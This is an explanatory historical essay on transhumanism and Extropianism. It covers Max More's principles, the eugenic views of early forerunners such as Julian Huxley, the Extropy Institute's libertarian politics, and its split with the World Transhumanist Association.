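# Transhumanism, Extropianism and the Political Conflicts of Their Silicon Valley Followers

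## What transhumanists and Extropians believe

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits on lifespan, mental ability and physical resilience. Extropianism was its first organised form. A small group in California developed it from 1988 through a magazine, an email list and conferences, combining the hope of outgrowing the human body with a strong preference for free markets. Some of the people who met through the group later shaped debate about artificial intelligence, and transhumanism more broadly has followers among Silicon Valley's founders and investors. Critics, and quite a few members of the movement, have accused these followers of betraying their own principles over democracy, race, embryo selection, transgender rights and their political associations.

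Max More, a British philosopher who co-founded the Extropian movement, wrote the modern definition of transhumanism in 1990. As he repeats it in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), the term covers philosophies of life that seek the "continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent ..." beyond human form and human limits, through science and technology and guided by "life-promoting principles and values". Because the definition refers to intelligent life rather than humanity, either machines or altered humans could continue this evolution. The definition also doesn't specify who should have the technologies. The Transhumanist FAQ, a collective text from 2003, refers to making them "widely available", and transhumanists have since argued over whether markets or governments should do this.

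More deliberately based the word "transhumanism" on "humanism". In his account, humanists hope to improve people through education and culture. Transhumanists share their trust in reason and science and their refusal to wait for supernatural help, but also want to improve human biology. The deeper difference is that More thinks human nature has no "claim on our allegiance". He sees it as one point on an evolutionary path, which people may move beyond.

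A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. More's *From Human to Posthuman* requires changes to genes, body and brain so great that it would no longer be useful to class the result as *Homo sapiens*. It also includes psychological criteria, such as the ability to reset one's own moods and motives. On this view, pacemakers, contact lenses and Prozac are first steps toward becoming posthuman, and a person partway there is "transhuman". Transhumanists also claim a right to change one's own body or leave it alone, which they call morphological freedom.

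Tom W. Bell, who launched the magazine *Extropy* with More, coined the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. In *From Human to Posthuman*, More calls it a measure of "intelligence, information, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". The list varies slightly from text to text; in *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) includes order and the capacity for improvement. Extropians seek to increase all of these. Extropy cannot be calculated, and More later explained that he had meant it as a metaphor, not a technical term. It is a loose statement of values with no rule for weighing one item against another, so two people can accept the whole list and disagree about almost any law. More's aim is progress without an end point, not the final state of perfection that critics often ascribe to him.

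### The hoped-for technologies

Transhumanists and Extropians place most of their hope in six technologies. Life extension would slow or abolish ageing, and with it most involuntary death. Cryonics means deep-freezing people at the point of clinical death in case later medicine can repair and revive them; nobody has yet been revived. Mind uploading would transfer a person's memories, feelings and character from the brain to a computer. Nanotechnology, as the engineer Eric Drexler popularised it in 1986, would assemble objects, including human bodies, atom by atom. Genetic engineering would alter the genes of adults and of children not yet conceived. Machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence and perhaps go on to improve itself. Many transhumanists expect this to bring the singularity, a time when change becomes too fast to foresee.

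Uploading depends on a theory of the mind as well as on engineering. More reports that most transhumanists are functionalists, who think that a belief or a desire is defined by its causes and effects and can exist in different materials. On this theory, if a brain's neurons were replaced one by one with synthetic parts that did the same work, the same person might well still exist. Someone who rejects functionalism will think that the person has died and that only a copy remains.

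### From Haldane to FM-2030

The wish is old. More's list of precursors includes the Marquis de Condorcet and Nikolai Fedorov. In his last book, published in 1795 after his death, Condorcet raised the possibility that the human lifespan would one day have no definite limit. Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox philosopher, wanted science to bring back everyone who had ever died. In the 1920s, British scientists turned the wish into a recognisable programme with particular technologies.

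On 4 February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, and published it as *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*. Part of it is written as an essay by a future student on the history of science. By the student's day artificial wombs are in general use and "less than 30 per cent of children are now born of woman" (quoted on the University of Birmingham's page *Ectogenesis*). The student finds the effect on social life "by no means wholly satisfactory". Six years later the crystallographer J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, which describes settlements in space and brains that live on without their bodies. Haldane became a Communist, and the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022) describes Bernal as a socialist.

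The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director of UNESCO, called such hopes "transhumanism". Reference works often date the word to his 1957 essay, but Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found it in a private note of 11 February 1951, in which Huxley was looking for a title for "the religion of the future". She also lists earlier users, including a French engineer in 1937 and a Canadian writer in 1940. Max More says that Huxley arrived at the word independently.

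Huxley's *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015) is surprisingly mild compared with More's writings. It opens by saying that man has become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", but it recommends better schooling, more attractive towns and techniques of spiritual development, and sums up the creed as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Most of that would pass as humanism by More's own test. But Dunér's work in Huxley's archive shows that Huxley had been developing a doctrine of deliberate human evolution since the 1910s, under other names, and that its practical side was eugenics. This makes it hard to accept More's view of Huxley as a forerunner who never turned the word into a philosophy.

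Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children or which children are born. Huxley argued for it for about forty years. In the 1920s he wanted society to control "the individual's right to bring children into the world". In 1930 he sat on a committee that sought to legalise eugenic sterilisation in Britain, where it was never legalised. He sharply distinguished this from the compulsory sterilisation that Germany introduced in 1933 and said that the operation should be voluntary, although he and his co-authors had written in 1931 that the people they had in mind could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded". He also favoured artificial insemination with sperm from selected donors. In 1935 he co-wrote a book against Nazi race theory that called race a myth, but Dunér records that he continued to express racist views himself that decade.

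Huxley had not left any of this behind when he wrote the essay on transhumanism. He served as president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Critics can fairly cite the essay's sentence "quality of people, not mere quantity, is what we must aim at", although Huxley is arguing there for a policy to check population growth and does not mention heredity. A reader who knew his other work still had good reason to hear a eugenic sense in it. A consensus in his profession does not explain his position. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) finds that early geneticists were far from unanimous, and that some openly opposed the movement.

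Huxley's support for eugenics was tied to his dislike of capitalism. He wanted equality partly as a means to eugenic selection. He argued that poor children are often shorter and do worse at school, but that bad food and bad schools might explain the gap. While those conditions persist, nobody can tell which differences are genetic. If everyone had the same diet and the same opportunities, the remaining differences would be hereditary, and a eugenic programme could select on them. He also held that the competitive, individualist system of his day wasted valuable genes and distorted life.

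Others on the left had similar ideas. The Fabian socialist Sidney Webb wrote in 1910 that no consistent eugenist could believe in laissez-faire: "He must interfere, interfere, interfere!" The American geneticist Hermann Muller moved to the Soviet Union in 1934, where he completed a book on a eugenic future. He presented it to Stalin and then judged it best to leave the country. Huxley reviewed it warmly. Dunér finds radicals, moderates and conservatives in the eugenics movement, so it was not wholly socialist. But the scientists whom transhumanists now claim as ancestors generally took the need for planning for granted and wanted to overcome the free market.

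Transhumanism became more individualist with Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher who began thinking about death in hospital after being wounded in the Second World War. His book *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) argued for cryonics, and his *Man into Superman* (1972) used the word "transhuman". Ettinger rejected collective creeds, and Farman recounts that he placed "Eastern Communism and Western humanism" among the "flakiest forms" of idealism. Cryonics suited his focus on the individual because a person could sign up for it without waiting for a government to reorganise society. It also gave the scattered enthusiasts for space, computing and long life something to do together.

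Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-born writer who later took the name FM-2030, tried to move beyond left-wing and right-wing politics, and proposed "up" as an alternative in his 1973 book *Up-Wingers*. He began teaching a course on "New Concepts of the Human" in New York in 1966. He expected limitless energy and food. His *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) included questionnaires for readers to score themselves, with points for how much they travelled and how far they had given up traditional family life. His politics were not purely individualist, as Dunér notes that he sometimes argued that humankind should decide jointly which genetic improvements to pursue. The cryonics organisation Alcor has held his body in cold storage since July 2000.

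By the 1990s, transhumanists had more or less reversed the position of Huxley's day. Max More recalls that many of them, perhaps most, were then broadly libertarian, meaning that they wanted little or no state. Dunér attributes this to two changes. Nazi and Soviet rule had discredited the rationally planned society, and the new transhumanists wanted to improve the individual rather than the population. The second change probably matters more, because improving a population requires somebody to decide for everyone, whereas people who want to improve themselves can each decide without a planner.

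That only partly explains the movement's support for the free market, though. A person can insist on choosing her own enhancements and still want taxes to pay for them, and Dunér points to modern transhumanists who favour a welfare state and national health insurance. More's 1990 definition doesn't settle the matter either. The rest of the explanation has to come from the people who organised the movement in California and their other beliefs.

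### Three meanings of "contradiction"

People who accuse transhumanists of contradicting themselves may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Inconsistency is a conflict within one person's views. A columnist might write in March that the state may never stop an adult from altering her own body, and in June that the state should forbid adults to take a drug that permanently sharpens the memory. If she means both without exceptions, they cannot both be right. But she may have changed her mind between the two columns, or she may allow an exception she didn't mention, such as for drugs that make people dangerous to others. To show that she is inconsistent, a critic must show that she held both views at the same time and in the same sense.

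Disagreement here means a conflict between people who share a label. For example, two members of a longevity club both hope to live to 200, but one wants the government to pay for the treatments and the other wants the government out of medicine. Their views conflict, but each may be coherent. Quoting one member against the other shows only that the club includes people with both views.

Members of an alliance share one aim but have other aims that are incompatible. Suppose a longevity club and a church campaign for the same candidate, who has promised the club faster approval of new drugs and the church a ban on embryo research. The club wants that research to continue. Nobody in this example holds conflicting beliefs. The club may have made a foolish bargain, and its members may deserve some blame if the ban passes, but those would be faults of judgement or conscience, while inconsistency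 is a fault of logic. An alliance can still lead to inconsistency. If the club's president starts to defend the ban in public while still calling for the research, he now holds both views himself.

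## The Extropy Institute and its libertarian principles, 1988 to 2006

Max More already hoped for a longer life and disliked the state before he moved to California. He grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, and in his teens he discovered life extension, science fiction, anarchism and free-market economics. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, he told McClellan (1995) that all of these seemed to be about "overcoming limits and increasing freedom". He mentioned freedom from gravity and death as well as individual freedom. On this view, taxation and old age are similar obstacles, so it makes sense to oppose both in one movement.

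After studying philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, O'Connor moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate and met Tom Bell, another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. O'Connor renamed himself Max More, as a reminder to keep improving. In 1988 the two launched the magazine *Extropy*.

Much of the movement's political history comes from James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who was not a neutral observer. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, argues that the Extropians' politics would keep transhumanism from ever winning a mass following. He was also helping to reorganise the World Transhumanist Association, a newer and politically broader body. In a footnote to another copy of the paper, *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he admits that Extropians suspected him of trying to turn the association into a vehicle for the left. Still, he posted his work to the Extropians'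 mailing list in January 2002, after correcting errors that More and his wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, had pointed out. Many of his claims can be checked against the list's archive, and at least one is wrong.

### The magazine, the list and the institute

Hughes reports that More and Morrow listed libertarian politics among the topics of *Extropy* in its first issue. In 1991 they published a pair of essays on order without government. Morrow's essay discussed "privately produced law", the economist David Friedman's proposal that competing firms could supply law and policing in place of the state. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a notice to prospective members, promised articles on smart drugs, nanotechnology, artificial wombs and "how to abolish income tax". More was then moving the magazine from print to the web.

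The email list began in 1991 and became the movement's main meeting place. Most people who thought of themselves as Extropians never met another one in person. In 1995 McClellan counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people reading the list. The institute's headquarters was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted that the institute barely had enough money to keep going. Thousands of people subscribed to the list over the following years, including several who later shaped the debate about AI.

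Sources disagree about when More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute. Vita-More, its last president, gave the date as 1990 in the institute's closing letter, *Next Steps* (2006), as did Cordeiro, a former director, in *The Principles of Extropy*. But the mission statement posted by More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, describes a tax-exempt educational corporation "founded in 1992 as an outgrowth of the Extropy journal". The better date for the corporation is 1992, because the mission statement is nine years closer to the event than the closing letter and refers to a legal body. The founders may have used the name informally before then. The institute certainly existed by 7 August 1992, when More signed an early version of his principles as its executive director, in a copy posted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

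The institute held five conferences, called Extro, between 1994 and 2001. At the first, in Sunnyvale, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that robots would inevitably supersede humans. The journalist Ed Regis attended, and his article in *Wired* in October 1994 brought the group far more attention than its own magazine had. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, gave the main address at the second conference in 1995.

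### The five principles of 1996

Max More issued the Extropian Principles in numbered versions. Version 2.6, of January 1996, is a full statement of the movement's early beliefs. Its five headings are boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Members remembered them by the acronym BEST DO IT SO.

Boundless expansion means seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and eventually a home beyond the Earth, and removing any political, cultural, biological or psychological limits that stand in the way. To the objection that people who don't die would run short of resources, More replies that when something becomes scarce its price rises, which leads people to use less of it, find substitutes and invent alternatives. He concludes that the price system prevents "any need for a brake on growth and progress". But the price system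 works only for things that somebody owns and sells, which excludes the air. More accepted this, and told McClellan that the remedy was to turn the oceans and the atmosphere into private property.

Under the principle of self-transformation, Extropians should improve themselves morally, intellectually and physically, and keep questioning their own beliefs. The methods range from meditation and accelerated learning to drugs and, eventually, a direct link between brain and computer. More also makes the document's most sweeping political statement under this heading, that coercion "is unacceptable to us" whether its purpose is the good of the whole or the protection of the person coerced.

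More defines dynamic optimism by contrasting it with faith. People with faith in the future expect God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve their problems, so they wait. A dynamic optimist expects a good future because she intends to work for it. He adds that some Extropians expected a singularity.

Under the principle of intelligent technology, people use science to overcome the limits set by biology, culture and environment, and eventually merge with their machines. More favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but in the same sentence refuses to "stifle evolutionary advancement". He doesn't say who should decide when a technology needs caution.

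### Spontaneous order

The fifth principle, spontaneous order, contains most of the political content. It refers to order that arises from many free choices, without a central planner. Max More sees it in evolution, ecosystems and brains, but his main example is the free market.

His argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose a flood closes a large copper mine. The price of copper rises, and without anyone having to tell them about the flood, plumbers who can easily use plastic pipe switch to it, while makers of electric motors, who have no good substitute, pay more and carry on. To get the same result, a planning office would have to know how badly each user needed copper and what each could use instead. Much of that knowledge exists only in the users' heads, and it changes from day to day. More concludes that price signals "embody more information than any person or organization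 could ever gather".

He then claims that society is leaving behind "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy". He expects power to be spread instead among many independent agents, who coordinate their plans through the economy. More does not call for overthrowing elected governments, and he grants that planned order has its place and that a pure free market has never existed. But he classes democracy with feudalism as a stage that people will outgrow, and he offers no evidence that they are outgrowing it. In 1996 the recent evidence pointed the other way, since much of eastern Europe and Latin America had just adopted competitive elections.

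Hayek's argument does little to support this prediction. It explains why a central office can't set the price of copper well, but elections settle other matters, such as what counts as theft and who may remove a bad government. Some of these must be settled before a market can start. Friedman's answer was that firms could sell law too. Some people may find that persuasive, but it needs its own defence, and the principles only refer to his book.

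The same problem arises when More turns from the economy to the body. Under self-transformation, he says that Extropians "vigorously resist" people who use the state to impose their own judgements about which self-experiments are safe, and that central control stifles "the choices and spontaneous ordering of autonomous persons". He thus applies the argument against controlling the price of copper to restrictions on Extropians' use of smart drugs.

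The argument is much weaker when applied to drug regulation. A regulator needs facts such as how often a pill damages the liver, which a trial with a few thousand patients can measure and a single office can publish. It doesn't have to coordinate the wants of millions of people. The price of the pill won't reflect the damage, at least until many buyers have fallen ill. In this case the central body may well know more than the individual.

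The regulator doesn't know how much risk a particular person would accept for a sharper memory or ten more years of life. This is the kind of private knowledge Hayek had in mind. It supports telling people what the trials found and letting them decide for themselves, but not a right to run experiments that endanger others, such as altering one's genes with a home-made virus that might spread. Hayek did not draw More's conclusion. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, which More later put on his reading list, he accepts safety regulations and public support for the poor, provided that they follow general rules.

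More needs a moral premise to get from "no one can plan an economy" to "no state should limit self-experiment", namely that nobody may force a competent adult to do something for her own good. He openly states this premise in his rejection of coercion, but it is independent of any claim about prices. Someone could accept it and still want a planned steel industry, or accept everything Hayek wrote and still want a drug regulator. Presenting the two ideas as one philosophy, as the principles do, makes a moral conviction look like a discovery about complex systems.

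### A philosophy without dogma

More also says that Extropians "refuse to be chained by any dogma, whether religious, political, or intellectual", but he praises the market under three of the document's five headings. His reading list also favors the market. The ten books he recommends first include Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for replacing the state with private firms, Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, and the economist Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource*, which argues that human ingenuity keeps resources from running out. *The Libertarian Idea* and *Markets, Entrepreneurs and Liberty* appear further down, and no book on the list argues for a welfare state.

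More warns that inclusion on the list doesn't imply full agreement, and that the principles can't replace independent thought. This is a fair but limited answer. Firm political views aren't dogma if their holder will revise them under criticism, as More did.

More (1998) posted a draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0*, containing seven principles, to the list on 4 September 1998. Hughes dates this version to 2000 and presents it partly as a response to European transhumanists, but their first meetings, in 1999 and 2000, came too late to have influenced it. More asked for criticism and said he wanted the style to feel "more sober". The draft still included spontaneous order. One member, Dan Fabulich, objected that the section endorsed capitalism much more strongly than before, and that capitalism wasn't necessarily the best idea. Six days later, in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*, More denied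 that he was defending markets as optimal, but he wanted to keep the passage. He wrote that its support for markets was one of the things that distinguished Extropianism from other kinds of transhumanism, and that he "wouldn't want to lose that uniqueness".

On 21 October More announced a near-final text in which "open society" had replaced spontaneous order. He had also changed the title of another principle from "Self-Ownership" to "self-direction", after conceding to Fabulich that the idea of ownership was "primarily political".

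Version 3.0 has seven principles. Self-transformation and intelligent technology kept their names, while boundless expansion became perpetual progress and dynamic optimism became practical optimism. The other three are open society, self-direction and rational thinking. This version drops the phrase "free market" and the prediction that people will outgrow democracy. More now says that Extropians can pursue their goals in "numerous types of open social orders", though not in theocracies or in authoritarian or totalitarian systems. He favours the rule of law and denies any attachment to particular economic structures as ultimate ends. The reading list now includes Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, a defence of democratic institutions that people can criticise and reform piece by piece. Hughes thinks the list still suggests a wish to replace the state with markets. He has a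 point about the first ten books, which are the same as in 1996, but Popper's book hardly fits that description.

More moved the rejection of coercion to the principle of self-direction but left it almost unchanged, and it still rules out force for "the good of the whole". He never says how broadly he means this. Taken literally, it would forbid any tax, including the taxes that pay for medical research. Most existing open societies would then violate it, which would make the document inconsistent. The document is consistent if More means only that nobody should interfere with a person's experiments on herself, which is the subject of the surrounding paragraphs.

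Walker (2000), in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, complained to the list about the new version. She said she had been chanting three of the old principles for years and now felt like a fool, because they hardly existed any more. To her the new ones sounded "practical and politically correct". But More continued in the same direction. In version 3.11, of 2003, which Cordeiro reprints, the fifth principle is titled "Open Society — Information and Democracy", whereas seven years earlier democracy had been presented as something people were leaving behind.

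### Was More a libertarian?

According to Hughes, More argued that Extropianism isn't libertarian, but More's own messages don't suggest that he rejected libertarianism himself. In a December 2001 message, *PHIL: Robert Nozick new book*, he discussed the philosopher Robert Nozick, who many readers thought had abandoned libertarianism. More thought Nozick still strongly agreed with a libertarian approach, without being totally committed to any one version of it, and described this position as "much like my own".

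More (2002) denied that an Extropian had to agree with him. In *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, he told the list that libertarian views fit self-direction and open society "extremely well". Other views were compatible if they were clearly meant to serve those two principles, but "highly statist" ones were not. He accepted that nationalist, racist and religious forms of transhumanism were possible. He thought the institute might make "narrow, tactical alliances" with less freedom-friendly transhumanists against powerful opponents of the technology, although he would rather build a movement that didn't need such partners.

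A libertarian can consistently say that their philosophy leaves room for others, but this openness left members unsure what made Extropians different. Randall (2001), in *Re: Politics, Extropians*, recalled that the combination of transhumanism and libertarianism was a major part of what had attracted him, and he wasn't sure what else set the group apart. Max More had said something similar three years earlier while defending spontaneous order.

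Hughes reports that in polls of the list in February and March 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or chose "anarchist/self-governance". In his footnotes to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he adds that 18% placed themselves on the American liberal left, 5% were conservatives or moderates, 7% were apolitical and 15% chose "other", most of whom, he says, wanted a minimal state. More than 80% were male and another 8% described their gender as neither, both, changing or something else, so women made up at most about 12%. Over half were 30 or younger. Some 30% earned less than $10,000 a year, presumably because many were students, while 24% earned $100,000 or more.

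These figures cover only people who chose to answer an online poll. Hughes doesn't say how many did, and the most active and opinionated subscribers were probably the most likely to take part. The polls also can't show whether the list had been more libertarian in 1996. They make it unlikely that the change from spontaneous order to open society had made the list politically mixed. But almost one respondent in five was on the left, which is evidence against treating all Extropians as libertarians.

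### Selfishness, the body and the women who left

The Extropians' sharpest outside critics were writers on technology and culture. Paulina Borsook, a contributor to *Wired*, debated More on the magazine's website in 1996 and, by Hughes's summary, accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. Her later book *Cyberselfish* extended her criticism to the libertarian culture of the whole high-technology industry. In *Escape Velocity*, Mark Dery accused the Extropians and similar groups of "body-loathing" because they wanted to leave their bodies behind.

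More had already answered very similar charges from McClellan in 1995. He insisted that the group was open to everyone and that its technologies would trickle down from the rich to the rest over the long run. Anyone could indeed join the institute for $30 a year, but that has no bearing on who could afford a new body. Lower prices in the long run also wouldn't help people who died before then. The prediction that prices would fall looks reasonable for pills, which are cheap to copy once invented, but much less so for treatments that take years of skilled labour.

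He was more convincing about the body, because people can want a better body, or several, without hating the one they have. "I like my body a great deal," he told McClellan, and explained that people who uploaded their minds would want new bodies. At a members' meeting the day before, another Extropian had hoped to have several, at least one of them female.

Moravec damaged the movement's reputation more than More's replies could repair. Dery had challenged him about what would happen to ordinary people once robots surpassed them. According to Hughes, who calls him a member of the Extropian board, Moravec replied that the social and economic effects hardly mattered, since people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Borsook complained of a similar indifference, but this was Moravec's view, and More's later writing contradicts it. In version 3.0 More says that self-transformation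 "implies not self-absorption" and adds a passage on benevolence as a virtue, though he says that benevolence doesn't oblige anyone to sacrifice their own interests.

Hughes also writes that some women left the list because of its "adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argumentation". He doesn't name them or say how many left, so the claim rests on his word, though the poll figures are consistent with it. Some women enjoyed the style. Romana Machado, a software engineer at Apple, told McClellan that people on the list knew her as "Mistress Romana" because she argued in a dominant manner.

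Vita-More (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, rejected a different part of Hughes's account, his statement that the movement had grown out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture". She called its founders an international group with varied political backgrounds, listing FM-2030 first. Her own political history partly supports her. She won local office in Los Angeles for the Green Party in 1992, but resigned after a year because, she said, the Greens were "too far left".

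### The proactionary principle and the end of the institute

In its last years the institute turned from describing a future society to opposing specific restrictions. President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics had published *Beyond Therapy*, a report on the use of medicine to enhance healthy people. The institute responded in February 2004 with an online meeting, the Vital Progress Summit. The institute's press release, *Artists for Smart Biotechnology!* (2004), calls the report "ultraconservative" and promises a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the precautionary principle.

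In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires people who want to introduce a new technology to show first that it won't do serious harm. More's proactionary principle reverses the burden of proof. Because he values the freedom to innovate, he requires anyone who proposes a restriction to justify it. They must judge the risks by the available science instead of public alarm, keep the measure in proportion to the size and likelihood of the harm, and account for the restriction's drawbacks, including the benefits people would lose.

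In a hypothetical case, a regulator considers holding back a heart drug for two years of further trials. The drug would save 500 people a year, so 1,000 people would die because of the delay. There is a one-in-ten chance that the drug has a hidden flaw that would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed, or 200 expected deaths. By this accounting, More would release the drug. A regulator whom the public blames only for the deaths that a drug causes might well hold it back, and More's principle is a useful corrective to that habit.

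However, this result depends on the one-in-ten chance of the flaw. If the chance were above one in two, the delay would save lives on balance. Researchers can make a decent estimate for a familiar kind of drug. For a newly designed organism released into the wild, nobody may be able to say whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and nobody could recall the organism afterwards. In such a case the decision depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof, and More places it on those who oppose going ahead.

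The principle is nevertheless more moderate than More's position in 1996, when he called coercion unacceptable even for the good of the whole. He now accepts that some restrictions are justified and asks their supporters to show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, a standard that a social democrat could use to argue with him.

By this time the old vocabulary was disappearing. Finney (2004), in *POLL: Principles of Extropy*, told the list that "extropianism and extropians are out; extropy and transhumanism are in". On 3 May 2006 Vita-More announced that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute. She called its mission "essentially completed" and said the board would concentrate on promoting the proactionary principle. Her letter mentioned a strategic plan but gave no financial reason. *Chapter's End*, a post on the sympathetic longevity blog Fight Aging!, broadly accepted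 that the institute had achieved its original goals, but judged that its chapter had really ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that the institute didn't intend to expand.

Eight years after More removed the free market from his principles, outsiders still associated the institute with it. Reason magazine noted in *Extropy Institute Closes* that the institute had formally avoided any political philosophy while attracting many libertarians. In History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), a contributor to a libertarian blog was sorry to lose "one of the most intriguing and unique libertarian organizations".

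## The split between libertarian and social democratic transhumanists

In early 1998, two philosophers in Britain, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of any politics. At the time, the Extropy Institute still listed the free market among its principles. Bostrom was a Swede at the London School of Economics. Pearce, a British utilitarian, hoped to abolish suffering in humans and other animals with drugs and, later, genetic engineering.

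Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, introduced the association by email on 2 February 1998, and the email's mission statement gives 1998 as the founding year. Some sources, including Hughes, date the founding to 1997. *The Next Digital Divide* (Ford, 2005) also gives 1997 and wrongly counts Hughes among the founders. Bostrom mentioned earlier discussions about creating the association, which may explain the 1997 date.

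Politics was only one reason for a separate organisation. The mission statement gives the aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline", and the association published a scholarly journal. Bostrom later wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the founders also wanted to bring in people "across the political spectrum" and to shed the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings.

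### The Transhumanist Declaration

Bostrom (1998) circulated a draft statement of beliefs, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, on 27 March, and in an email of 8 April he called it the Transhumanist Declaration. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) credits 22 authors, including Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Tom Morrow. The leading Extropians therefore helped to write the document that Hughes later contrasted with their own principles. The two do differ, but Hughes exaggerated the difference.

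The split is clearest on catastrophic risk. Point five of the Transhumanist Declaration describes two possible tragedies. "Technophobia" and needless prohibitions could keep people from the benefits of technology, or an accident or war involving advanced technologies could wipe out intelligent life. The Extropian Principles of 1996 had only half a sentence on caution.

Point six of the Transhumanist Declaration calls for forums where people can debate what needs to be done, and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". This assumes that a society must make some decisions collectively, whereas the Extropians' spontaneous order left nearly everything to individuals and prices. Hughes goes too far in reading the clause as support for democracy, because it doesn't mention democracy and a benevolent dictator could agree to it. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ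 explicitly recommends stable democratic traditions and an international rule of law, partly so that humans and posthumans can live together safely.

Point seven commits transhumanists to "the well-being of all sentience", including animals, artificial minds and any extraterrestrials. The March draft had referred only to "scientific humanism". Hughes thinks Pearce influenced the new wording, and calls it a commitment to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. But a person can care about the well-being of every creature without believing it's right to sacrifice one for the greater benefit of others. The clause does move the emphasis away from individual self-improvement, the Extropians' main subject.

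Point seven ends by saying that transhumanism does not support any party, politician or platform. The March draft had called transhumanism "politically neutral" but also said that most transhumanists believe in individual freedom.

Work on the frequently asked questions lasted until early 1999. *WTA Update 3* gives the document's length as 15,000 words, and Bostrom recalls that more than fifty people commented on drafts. One question is whether only the rich will benefit. The document first answers that technologies grow cheaper, much as More had told McClellan. It then concedes that a method of raising intelligence might at first be so expensive that only the rich could buy it, after which they would become cleverer and make still more money. The document advises against a ban. If a society finds the inequality unacceptable, it could raise taxes and pay for genetic enhancement through social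 security. The document doesn't take a position on whether a society ought to find it unacceptable, so a libertarian and a social democrat could both endorse the answer.

### Finney's objection

James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980. In 2001 he met Bostrom and Mark Walker, the philosopher who edited the association's journal, to plan a more formal organisation. The association soon had a constitution and an elected board, with Bostrom as chair and Hughes as secretary. During this reorganisation, on 6 January 2002, Hughes posted his essay on the politics of transhumanism to the Extropians' list.

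More replied within hours that he found the essay "disturbing in its tone, slant, and apparent intent". He complained that Hughes had quoted a European who compared conversation at a conference with argument on an email list, where people are always less polite. Hughes answered that he had written the essay before joining the association and that it didn't represent the association's views. He added that Extropians had "routinely flamed" him for his socialist opinions over eight years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist on the executive committee, expected the association to stay open to all sides and said he would leave if it began publishing papers against the singularity.

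On 9 January the programmer Hal Finney, whom Bostrom later remembered as one of the list's more thoughtful regulars, raised a better objection. Suppose a woman wants an implant that would sharpen her memory and harm nobody else. Libertarians think she may have it, so Finney reasoned that anyone who disagrees with them must think the government may stop her. But in point four of the Declaration, transhumanists advocate "the moral right" of people to extend their mental and physical capacities. If she has a moral right to the implant, it would be wrong for society to interfere. So the association had adopted the libertarian position on the one question that matters to transhumanists, while claiming to be neutral. Finney wondered whether this was an attempt to "sneak in libertarianism through the back door".

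Mark Walker replied that the association ought to answer but couldn't yet, because its stewardship was still passing from Bostrom and Pearce to an elected body. He asked whether Finney would wait.

Finney's argument depends on treating two kinds of right as one. A right against interference obliges other people to leave the woman alone, while a claim to public provision obliges them to help her, for instance by paying for the implant through their taxes. On Finney's reading, point four gives the woman only the right against interference. Libertarians accept that right but reject the claim to provision because they regard the tax as coercion. A social democrat can accept both. Social democrats differ from libertarians mainly over taxes, property and public services. Many dislike laws against private conduct as much as libertarians do, although Finney had defined them as people who want to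 regulate harmless acts.

A later survey shows that people do hold both views. Hughes (2017), in *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, lists the fourteen statements that best identified left-wing readers of his institute's website. One is that government should provide everyone with basic medical insurance. Another repeats point four of the Declaration almost word for word. Among readers who called themselves technoprogressives, 90% agreed with at least ten of the fourteen.

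Finney was right, however, that the Declaration isn't neutral. Anyone who thinks voters may ban enhancement to protect human dignity, or to keep people equal, has to reject point four. Its premise is a liberal one that libertarians share with much of the left. It is also a problem for anyone who wants the state to keep unsafe enhancements off the market, as Hughes did.

The quarrel didn't stop the two groups from working together. *WTA Officers and Membership* (Hughes, 20 January 2002) listed More, Vita-More and Finney himself as members of the association's wider decision-making body. The Extropy Institute soon became a formal affiliate. That November Lee Daniel Crocker, who also co-wrote the Declaration, wrote that he had no interest in associating with anyone who wasn't "fighting both death AND taxes", but saw no reason the groups couldn't cooperate on common goals. A member of both organisations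 was tired of the assumption that one membership made a person a libertarian and the other a socialist.

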